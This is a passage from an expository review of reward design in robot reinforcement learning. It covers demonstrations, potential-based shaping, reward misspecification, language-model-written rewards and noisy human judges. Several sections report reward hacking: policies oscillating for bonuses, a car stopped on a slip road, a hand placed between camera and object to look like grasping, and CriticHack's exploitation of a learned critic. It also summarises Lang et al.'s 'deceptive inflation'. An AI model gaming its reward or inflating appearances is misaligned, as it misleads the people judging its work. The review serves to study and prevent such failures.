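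Relabelling is impossible for some tasks. It needs a set of alternative goals, a way to tell which of them an outcome satisfies, and a rule that can score an attempt against any of them. A towel corner that lands 10 cm from its target can be relabelled, because the landing point could have been the target. So can a pour of 150 ml when the goal was 200 ml. But no change of target makes a crumpled shirt count as a neat fold, or a spill as a clean pour. The designer could define every arrangement of the cloth as a goal, but the robot would then spend much of its training learning to make crumpled heaps. The goal must also stay fixed during an attempt, according to Jangir, Alenyà and Torras (2019) in *Dynamic Cloth Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. And the learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from data that its current policy did not produce.

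### Adding demonstrations to reinforcement learning

Demonstrations can supply the successes that chance and relabelling don't. Researchers have stored them in the algorithm's memory, added a training term based on them, and started the robot's attempts from positions in them.

In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) put human demonstrations in DDPG's replay buffer. The buffer stores the past steps that DDPG learns from, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Because DDPG is off-policy, the steps can come from a person. For each task, someone guided a robot arm by the wrist through 100 insertions of a part into a socket, which took 10 to 15 minutes in total. Vecerik and colleagues loaded the steps from these demonstrations into the buffer before training and never deleted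 them, so the algorithm had successes to learn from before the robot's first attempt.

They also sped up credit assignment. Their algorithm replayed a step more often if its estimate of Q was badly wrong, and it used $n$-step returns, which add up the recorded rewards over several steps before falling back on the estimate:

$$R_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^n\, Q(s_n, \pi(s_n))$$

One update can then carry a reward back $n$ steps instead of one.

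In four simulated insertion tasks, this method with a sparse reward outperformed DDPG without demonstrations, even when DDPG had a hand-tuned shaped reward. It usually inserted the part in a quarter to half as many steps as the person took. Training a policy purely to imitate the person worked poorly on every task. A single demonstration was enough for inserting a flexible clip, which surprised Vecerik and colleagues because each demonstration contains only one rewarded step. The method also learned clip insertion on a real robot arm. But the tasks lasted only about 25 steps, and the part was already fixed to the gripper, so the robot never had to discover how to grasp it.

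Nair and colleagues attempted something longer, a tower of up to six blocks in simulation, with 100 demonstrations that they recorded in virtual reality. They combined HER with a demonstration buffer and added an imitation loss, a term that penalises the policy for departing from the person's actions:

$$L = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\big]$$

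Here $a_i$ is the person's action in state $s_i$. The bracket equals 1 if that action has a higher estimated value than the policy's own, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore copies the person only where the person seems to do better, and it can outperform the demonstrations.

With a reward only for the complete tower, this method stacked three blocks in 99% of trials. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 1% with the same demonstrations, and HER without demonstrations never succeeded. Starting with behaviour cloning and then switching to reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone. The Q network was still untrained at the switch, and its poor estimates ruined the cloned policy almost immediately.

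Nair and colleagues also removed the imitation loss and left the demonstrations in the buffer. Learning to stack three blocks then took about twice as long. With four blocks and a point for each block in place, the robot added one block to the tower and stopped, because another move might have knocked the tower over and lost the points. Keeping demonstrations in the buffer had been enough for a five-second insertion, but not for a longer task in which a mistake could undo earlier progress.

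Starting some attempts partway through a demonstration gave mixed results. When only a complete tower of four blocks earned a reward, this raised the success rate from 1% to 54%. With three blocks it lowered the rate from 99% to 89%, perhaps because the robot practised the later stages too much. Starting partway also requires someone to put the arm and blocks into a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real table. The figures for tall towers are uncertain because Nair and colleagues could do only two training runs per method for four and five blocks, and one for six.

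In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand that can move in 24 independent ways. For each task, they first trained a policy to imitate 25 demonstrations, then continued training it with reinforcement learning, keeping an imitation term whose weight shrank over time. Imitation alone usually failed. In the hammering task, for example, the policy often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The table gives the hours of simulated practice needed to reach a 90% success rate.

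| Task | Sparse reward with demonstrations | Shaped reward, no demonstrations | Sparse reward, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball to a target | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 | never |
| Turning a pen in the hand | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

The pen is the only task that the robot learned from the sparse reward alone, because random finger movements sometimes turn a pen to the right angle. They practically never open a latched door. (The pen demonstrations came from a policy trained on a shaped reward, since people found it hard to turn a virtual pen without a sense of touch.)

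*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) gives direct evidence that demonstrations work by steering exploration. It compares R2D3, a system that learns from demonstrations, with the same system without them. In one simulated task, the system had to push a particular block onto a sensor. After five billion steps, R2D3 was still far from solving the task regularly, but it already made many more task-relevant moves than the version without demonstrations.

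### The same methods on cloth

Jangir and colleagues applied Nair and colleagues' approach to a simulated napkin, using 20 scripted demonstrations. Depending on the task, the robot had to fold the napkin diagonally, fold it sideways by swinging a corner to a place the gripper couldn't reach, or swing the free edge of a hanging napkin onto a table. It received a reward only when the chosen corners landed within a set distance of their targets.

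The robot learned all three tasks with both HER and demonstrations. Without demonstrations, it did about as well on the diagonal fold, although training was unstable, and considerably worse on the two swinging tasks. Without HER, its success rate stayed near zero on every task despite the demonstrations. According to an earlier passage in the same paper, however, the robot solved the diagonal fold with demonstrations but without HER, so it is uncertain how much HER contributed to that task.

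The swinging tasks plausibly need demonstrations, because success depends on the speed and path of the whole motion. When Jangir and colleagues varied both at random in the scripted sideways fold, its success rate dropped from 99% to 8%, while the diagonal fold was unaffected. But the simulation made the tasks easier. The gripper was a ball that stuck to the cloth, the napkin started without wrinkles, its layers could pass through each other, and the policy received the exact positions of eight points. The goals were also corner positions, which work far better with relabelling than a goal such as neatness would.

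### A sparse reward and a better starting policy

In the ten-choice example, a robot that chooses at random has practically no hope of learning from the reward, while one that has copied a person can learn from it quite well. Whether a reward is sparse therefore depends on both the reward and the policy that starts learning from it. The starting state matters too. According to Nair and colleagues, lifting a box became the easiest of the three HER tasks once half of the attempts began with the box in the gripper, though the reward was the same.

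Experiments with language models test this more directly, because researchers can choose how good the starting model is. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports four methods that never received a reward on a hard task and ended with a success rate of zero. Two of them tried to assign credit to individual steps, but that does not help when no attempt earns a reward. About five times as much training did not help either. When the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time, every method learned the task.

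In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles in which the right action was rare. Each run learned the action either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of which happened was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the right action succeeds. A run had even odds of learning the action when that number was about 35. The threshold depends on the learning rate, the algorithm and the size of the model, and it may be quite different for robots. As a rough illustration, suppose a robot makes one attempt a minute at the ten-choice task, in groups of 16. Choosing at random, it would need about 70 years to expect 35 groups with a success, and the 80% copy would need about 11 hours.

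Many robots now start from something like the 80% copy. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) starts with vision-language-action models already trained on demonstrations and gives them only a success or failure signal at the end of each attempt. To spread the credit across steps, the method estimates how much each step improved the chance of success and sped up the task, then weights it accordingly in training. On three real two-armed tasks, success rates rose from 36% to 92%, 44% to 88%, and 12% to 38%. The task with the lowest starting rate also gained least, which is consistent with the exploration argument, though that task may just have been the hardest. RECAP, another method for such models, also applies a sparse reward after pre-training on demonstrations.

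Sparse rewards can cause problems even when a robot starts from a pre-trained model. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning such a model in simulation did not converge reliably with a binary reward, while a reward that accounted for progress led to faster learning and more successes. Because a binary reward scores a clumsy success the same as an efficient one, the algorithm again has little to compare once most attempts succeed. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) notes that binary rewards are common on real robots but often require a lot of practice.

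Sparse rewards are thus hard to learn from when a robot starts with almost no chance of success. Copying a person, at least roughly, is a direct remedy, but alternatives include relabelled goals, easier starting states and simulated examples. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations*, Kilinc, Hu and Montana (2019) let a simulated object learn to travel to its target without a robot, then rewarded the robot for moving the object in the same way. With this method, no person has to give demonstrations, which they describe as expensive and only as good as the demonstrator.

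Before recording demonstrations, a designer can run the starting policy a few hundred times and count the successes to see whether sparse rewards will be a problem. If 300 attempts produce none, the success rate is probably below 1%, and the robot needs a better starting policy.

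## Shaped rewards and how they mislead

A designer whose robot almost never succeeds can give it a better starting policy or change the reward. Changing the reward usually means shaping it, which adds rewards for progress to the reward for finishing the task. Shaping takes a few lines of code and no demonstrations, so it is often the first thing people try. But the robot learns to maximise the total reward, and the highest total may no longer come from doing the task.

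### A progress bonus that backfires

Suppose a gripper starts ten steps away from a cloth and only has to reach it. At each step it can move closer, move away or stay where it is. The designer pays 1 for every step towards the cloth, charges nothing for moving away, and pays an extra 10 when the gripper arrives, which ends the attempt. The discount factor is 0.99. A gripper that goes straight to the cloth earns

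$$\sum_{t=0}^{9} 0.99^t + 10 \times 0.99^9 \approx 9.6 + 9.1 = 18.7$$

A gripper that steps forward, then back, then forward again for ever earns 1 on every other step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

The better the learning algorithm, the more reliably it will find the second behaviour.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider the name unfair because the machine has correctly optimised a flawed reward. The flaw is reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward function scores and what the designer wants. They add that in many known cases, the machine moves in circles to collect the same reward repeatedly.

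A larger bonus for arriving would fix the example only if it exceeded about 49. From one step away, the gripper can finish and earn 1 plus the bonus, or step back and keep oscillating, which is worth $0.99 \times 50.3 \approx 49.7$. With a discount factor of 0.999, the bonus would have to exceed about 499. Whether the reward describes the right task therefore depends here on the discount factor, which people usually treat as a setting of the algorithm.

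Subtracting 1 for each step away works better. The oscillating gripper then receives $1 - 0.99 + 0.99^2 - \dots \approx 0.5$, far less than it would by finishing.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell turned this kind of charge into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

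$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes: the potential of each state along the way is added when the robot arrives and an equal amount is subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last terms remain. The last term disappears if the attempt ends in a state with a potential of 0. It also disappears if the attempt never ends and the potentials are bounded, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards 0. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

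For the gripper, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps left to reach the cloth, so $\Phi$ is −10 at the start and 0 at the cloth. The table compares three behaviours under three rewards.

| Behaviour | Bonus for arriving only | Plus 1 for each step closer | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cloth | 9.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 10 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 10 |

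The last column is the first column plus 10. The robot still gets guidance from the start, since its first step earns 1.09 if it moves closer, 0.10 if it stays and −0.89 if it moves away.

A time limit can break the guarantee. If the program stops every attempt after 50 steps, about 60% of the last state's potential stays in the return, so the robot gains by ending somewhere with a high potential. The designer can avoid this by counting the final potential as 0 wherever the attempt stops.

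The proof holds for any potential, including a useless one, so it doesn't help in choosing $\Phi$. The ideal choice is the value function of the best policy. With that potential, the best action in any state has an average shaped reward of 0 and every other action has less, so the robot would only need to look one step ahead. But anyone who knows that function has already solved the task, so people guess. Distance is a reasonable guess for reaching. Covered area is a riskier guess for flattening a shirt, because a robot that picks up a crumpled shirt usually makes it cover less of the table before it covers more. Shaping lowers the robot's reward when it picks up the shirt and makes up the difference only when the shirt lies flat. The best policy is unchanged, but a robot early in training may learn not to pick up the shirt.

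Potential-based shaping also preserves whatever is wrong with the original reward. If a crumpled heap passes the test for a half fold, it still passes after shaping.

### How experts write rewards in practice

Few designers seem to use this guarantee. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and judged that at least 13 used shaped rewards. The added terms rewarded the car for keeping to the middle of its lane, for overtaking, for not changing lanes, or for steering straight at all times. Each term is a hint about how to drive that is wrong in some situations. A car rewarded for not changing lanes, for example, is encouraged to stay beside a swerving driver.

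The review looked closely at ten of the papers, eight of which had shaped rewards. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from the reward for the task, and none discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy, though one reported that its racing car took slower lines because the reward was higher near the centre of the track. In seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check, a drive that crashed halfway scored higher than leaving the car parked.

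They also asked how the rewards had been designed and got answers for eight papers. In every case the reward came from trial and error. The researchers wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at the result, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. This is better evidence than the conversations with engineers that Abbeel and Ng relied on, though it covers only eight papers in one field.

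Trial and error catches crude mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, and suggest that the designers had noticed and removed them. For subtler loopholes, they recommend changing a behaviour that looks wrong just enough to remove the fault, then comparing the returns of the two versions, which anyone can do on paper. If the faulty version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. The calculation for the oscillating gripper is one such check.

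In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for a very simple game. A simulated creature lives on a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward function is only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

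A reward of 1 whenever the creature was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped the reward, and 53% submitted one whose best policy was not the best policy for the game. Most of these faulty rewards worked in the easy layout, where the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but failed in the hard one, where they were in opposite corners. Of all 30 submitted rewards, 25 were correct for the easy layout and only 14 for the hard one.

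The main cause was that participants judged each state separately. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 to being both. They considered quenching thirst more important than quenching hunger, so they gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. This ranks the states sensibly, but it fails as a reward because the creature can stand by the water and collect 0.3 at every step, which adds up to about 30 at a discount factor of 0.99. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Of the participants, 83% judged states this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

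Booth and colleagues also found that people overfit their rewards, tuning them to one algorithm and its settings at the expense of others. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, a standard algorithm kept the creature fed for 138,092 of a million training steps with a discarded reward, but for only 1,031 with the reward the participant chose.

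A larger computer experiment supports this. Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner on 5,196 different rewards for the game and ranked the rewards by how well the learner did with each. They then repeated the training with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. With one reward, the learner kept the creature fed for about 94,000 steps at 0.8 but about 13,000 at 0.99.

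The overfitting result in the human study should be discounted somewhat. Participants could win a bonus if their combination of reward, algorithm and settings ranked near the top, so it was reasonable for them to fit the reward to the algorithm. Comparing rewards across three algorithms also gave each discarded reward several chances to beat the final one. It is harder to explain away the finding that participants wrote wrong rewards. They had only four numbers to choose, a perfect simulator and a correct answer made up of zeros and ones, whereas someone writing a reward for folding a shirt also has to decide which quantities to measure.

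### Rewards that pass every test and fail later

The opposite-corner failures are part of a wider pattern. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes reward design as a cycle, which may never end for a self-driving car. The designer writes a reward that works in every situation tried so far, then meets a new situation where it produces bad behaviour and revises it.

One remedy is a program that looks early for situations where the written reward fails. It treats that reward as evidence about what the designer wants, reliable only for the situations the designer has already considered. It keeps a range of rewards that fit this evidence, picks a new situation that should narrow the range most, and asks the designer for a reward that works there. In a simplified driving task with six reward terms, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen situations faster than waiting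 for failures to turn up. The method needs a simulator that can produce these situations, which for laundry means simulating cloth that bunches and sticks like real cloth.

A reward can also fail when the learner becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game, and trained neural networks of increasing size on them. In one traffic task, the real aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge a car from the slip road, which slowed the motorway slightly. Larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the motorway traffic no longer had to brake, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

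Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the real aim, and with four of them, the results dropped suddenly as the networks grew. A designer who tests a reward with a small network may therefore see nothing wrong with it.

Pan and colleagues also sorted the flaws by type. Four rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and one of these did harm. Four measured the wrong thing, and three of these did harm. The ninth measured the right thing in too small an area, and it also did harm. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern matters for learning from demonstrations because Abbeel and Ng's method, which learns only the weights, would correct the kind of flaw that was mostly harmless here.

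### Walking robots

The best evidence in favour of hand-written rewards comes from legged robots. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) count four-legged robots that cross rough terrain among the successes of reinforcement learning in simulation, and say that these successes rely on rewards that people wrote and tuned by hand. This concession is more persuasive because they call the practice slow and brittle and built a system to replace it.

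Hand-written rewards work unusually well for walking. A simulator provides the robot's speed, its height above the ground and the effort in each joint, and a fall is easy to detect. An engineer can see within seconds that a gait is wrong, add a term to the reward and train again, with many simulated robots practising at once. The first reward may be badly wrong, but engineers correct it many times before they use the resulting gait on a real robot.

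Hand-written rewards therefore tend to be wrong at first but much less so in their final form, at least where corrections are easy to make. Shaped rewards have also worked for manipulation. Rajeswaran and colleagues' simulated hand learned all four of its tasks with them, although far more slowly than with a sparse reward and demonstrations. Rewards for folding are harder to correct because both the simulators and the scores are less reliable.

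### Letting a language model write the reward

If trial and error works when it takes little enough time and effort, a program might do it instead of an engineer. Eureka (2023) has a language model write the reward as code. The model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then proposes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy does best on the task, and gives the model a record of how each term of that reward changed during training. The model then writes a new batch, and the loop repeats.

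*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes one real round in which a simulated arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight ran without errors. The best one produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. A current language model evidently can't predict which of its rewards will work, any more than Booth and colleagues' participants could, but it has the advantage of being able to try eight at a time.

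Lee and colleagues argue that Eureka uses too little information about how policies behave. Two policies can have the same success rate and reward statistics but behave quite differently, and Eureka uses no visual record of how either one moves. In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target, but with Eureka's reward it threw the package to the target instead.

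Their Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds a model that can interpret video, and each round goes as follows:

1. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and touching it with both hands.
2. It writes several reward functions, with a term for each subtask, and the system trains a policy on each.
3. The model watches recordings of each policy, scores every subtask between 0 and 1, and explains the score.
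4. The system keeps the reward with the best average score. The model then rewrites unclear subtasks and revises the reward to deal with the faults it saw.

With the package, an early policy leaned its chest against the box and shoved. The box reached the target, so a success rate would have shown nothing wrong. The video model noticed that the hands were hardly touching the box, and RDA changed the term for forward progress to

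$$r_{\text{forward}} = (\text{forward motion of the box}) \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

where $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure the contact of each hand. The humanoid now earned nothing for moving the box unless both hands were on it. Over the rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1, while Eureka's reward reached 0.28.

RDA's new term rewards how the robot moves the package, which is right because the instruction specified this. It departs from the textbook advice, noted by Knox and colleagues, to reward outcomes and leave the method to the robot. Many other household requests also depend on the method. For example, someone who asks for a tray of glasses to be moved to the sink cares about how it gets there.

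On 12 simulated tabletop tasks, policies trained on RDA's rewards succeeded in 90% of trials and those trained on Eureka's in 87%, compared with 74% for the hand-written shaped rewards that came with the tasks and 17% for sparse rewards. On four harder tasks with a humanoid, policies trained on RDA's rewards followed instructions better than those trained on Eureka's (0.70 against 0.47) but succeeded less often (42% against 52%), while those trained on hand-written rewards succeeded in fewer than 10% of trials. GPT-4.1 scored how well the policies followed instructions, and RDA used GPT-5, a model from the same company. If the two models miss the same faults, RDA's scores for following instructions are too high.

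These methods depend heavily on simulation. For each tabletop task, RDA trained 20 policies for 50 million steps each. At 30 actions a second, a single real robot would need more than a year to complete all 20 training runs. The reward code also reads positions and contacts directly from the simulator.

### What the search leaves unsolved

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, to find out which of these systems works best. It rebuilds 14 published methods in a common framework and compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks. All six use the same language model, and five of them get the same amount of training, with eight rewards in each of five rounds. The sixth trains far fewer policies.

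REvolve, a method that keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones, did best on most sets of tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart. Of 30 design choices tested, only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as giving the language model a summary of the results instead of the raw record. Combining a few simple choices produced two new methods that beat the published ones.

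More rounds improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's own. The researchers compared each round's best reward with the task's hand-written reward, after removing any potential-based shaping from both. Between the first and last rounds, the difference clearly shrank in one of the 40 combinations of method and tabletop task and grew in ten. Most revisions only adjusted the weights. The search found rewards that were easier to learn from, which is useful, but they did not necessarily describe the task better.

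A separate measure has to select the best of what the language model writes. On the humanoid tasks, most of the methods used the benchmark's reference reward, which people had written. For walking, this reward multiplies terms for standing upright, moving at about 1 metre per second and using little effort. Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the full reference reward. Human raters judged all nine policies unnatural, and several of the policies flailed frantically. To check whether something odd in training had caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned similarly high rewards.

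The reference reward for walking therefore accepts behaviour that nobody would call walking. This qualifies the success of legged robots but doesn't negate it. Engineers working on a real robot keep watching it and making corrections, whereas a benchmark's reward stays fixed while successive systems optimise against it.

A policy for scratching a patient's itch had a more serious fault. At one point it pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, yet it still earned at least 75% of the reference reward. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but when a penalty is one term in a long sum, a policy can push violently for a moment and still score well.

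The human judgements came from two of the researchers, who rated 257 recordings for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). They didn't know which method had produced each recording, but they knew the purpose of the study. The table shows the rank correlations between their ratings and the benchmark's score.

| Simulated tasks | Completion | Naturalness |
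|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm at a table | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo: simple walkers and reachers | 0.57 | not rated |
| Assistax: caring for a patient | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 0.26 | ratings too uniform |
| All tasks | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The two lowest completion figures, for the patient and the humanoid, have opposite explanations. Raters were more generous than the benchmark on the patient task because the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the skin. The benchmark could read the contact from the simulator, so its completion scores were probably more accurate there. Raters were far harsher than the benchmark on the humanoid because they could see that it wasn't walking, which the formula could not detect.

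Replacing the human raters with a video model doesn't bring the ratings closer to the benchmark's score. On average, the human completion ratings differed from that score by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, for both weak and strong policies. The ratings from the video model, Claude Opus 5, were about as close for weak policies, but differed by about 0.42 for strong ones. A search that relies on such a model has the least guidance when choosing between a good policy and a very good one.

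*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests making naturalness part of the objective, which would require people to agree on what is natural. When two raters scored the same recordings, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, though the naturalness figure is rough because it comes from only 17 recordings. The raters were colleagues who had built the benchmark together, and people who had never met would probably agree less.

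## Subjective goals, where success is a person's judgement

The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed less about naturalness than about completion, probably because naturalness is partly a matter of opinion.

A goal is subjective when a person's judgement decides whether the robot has succeeded. One way to recognise such a goal is to ask whether a perfect measurement could show that the person is wrong. Someone who says that nothing spilled is wrong if there are 5 g of water on the table, so avoiding spills is not a subjective goal. Folding a towel neatly is subjective, because its owner can still find the fold sloppy when the edges line up to the millimetre, and the measurement doesn't make that judgement wrong.

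By this test, avoiding spills is an objective goal, even if a few drops are hard for a robot to detect. Stacking six blocks is also objective, because anyone can see when the tower is complete, though a robot may need millions of attempts to build it once. Better sensors would help with detecting spills and better exploration would help with learning to stack, and neither requires a person's opinion about what counts as success.

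People also call a goal subjective when preferences differ from person to person. One customer wants towels folded in halves, and another wants thirds with the label inside. It is easy to check whether a fold meets either preference, so the only information the robot needs is which customer owns the towel.

Everyday instructions often mix these cases. "Folded" is mostly objective, since it concerns layers and edges, though the line between a bad fold and no fold is unclear. "Neatly folded" is subjective. "Folded as I like it" combines preferences the owner could write down, such as folding in thirds, with a sense of neatness the owner may be able to recognise but not describe. Whether "poured gently" is subjective depends on the reason for the request. If the aim is to avoid splashing, a camera can check the result, but if a host wants the pour to look unhurried, success depends on the guests'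 impression.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A person can misjudge success even when the goal is subjective. An owner who glances at a towel may accept a fold they would reject after picking it up. A true success is an attempt the owner would accept after looking at it carefully from every side.

Suppose a policy truly succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts. A person wrongly passes a fraction $a$ of the failures and wrongly rejects a fraction $b$ of the successes. If each pass earns 1 and each rejection 0, the policy's average score is

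$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

With $a = b = 0.2$, a policy that succeeds half the time scores 0.50, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.56. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06, so telling them apart takes nearly three times as many attempts. If $a + b = 1$, the person passes successes and failures equally often and the score contains no information about how often the policy succeeds, and if $a + b$ is greater than 1, worse policies score higher.

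*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for GRPO, which compares attempts in groups. In the paper's analysis, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noisy rewards. As long as $1-a-b$ is positive, errors mainly slow learning and don't change the policy that training eventually reaches. In the experiments, a small language model learning to write Python code improved when this quantity was positive and got worse when it was negative.

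*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that moderate noise does little harm when the reward comes from unit tests, which check whether code works. The best average test score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. All the runs used the same random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The formula treats the two kinds of error alike, but some experiments found that wrongly passing failures did more harm than wrongly rejecting successes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reported this after flipping rewards at random in training with DDPG, and *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reported it for rewards from vision-language models. A likely reason is that a robot fails most of the time early in training. Suppose it succeeds in 5% of attempts. Passing 30% of failures would shrink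 the measured gap between policies to 70% of its true size, and so would rejecting 30% of successes. But passing failures also makes the scores far more variable, so comparing two policies takes six to seven times as many attempts as it does when successes are rejected. Once the robot succeeds in 95% of attempts, wrongly rejecting successes is more harmful.

### Failures that look like successes

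The calculation so far assumes that the person makes errors at the same rate whatever the robot does. Suppose instead that policy A succeeds in 60% of its attempts and fails in obvious ways, so the person misjudges only 5% of its failures and 5% of its successes. Policy B succeeds in 50%, but its failures look good and the person passes 40% of them. The scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.6 = 0.59 \qquad \text{B: } 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.675$$

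Policy B ranks higher although it is worse, and it would do so whenever the person judged more than 23% of its failures to be successes. More attempts would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked closer to that goal. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle. This required no intention to deceive, because training strengthened whatever people preferred. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

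Grasping is an objective goal, but the people watching did not judge it reliably. Judgements of subjective goals are also unreliable when the judge sees only part of the result, such as the top layer of a folded towel.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when people judge from incomplete views. In their model, a person sees observations $o$, forms a belief $B$ about what really happened, and prefers the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. Training on these preferences maximises

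$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[\,G(s')\,\big]$$

instead of the true return $G(s)$. Here $s$ is the full course of the attempt, and $s'$ is a course of events that the person considers possible. The policy thus learns to look as good as it can. Lang and colleagues prove that if this makes the policy worse than the best one, it must show at least one of two faults. Deceptive inflation makes the result look better than it is, as when a robot tucks a crumpled corner out of sight. Overjustification spends effort on appearances, as when a robot keeps smoothing a finished towel in front of the camera. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view.

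In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a real robot arm, with a neural network as the judge. They trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. They then ran the policies on the arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

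| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's exact check | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer made the robot succeed more often, but it also nearly tripled how often the robot opened the wrong drawer. The robot's wrong-drawer rate was 14 percentage points higher than with the exact check (95% interval: about 4 to 25 points).

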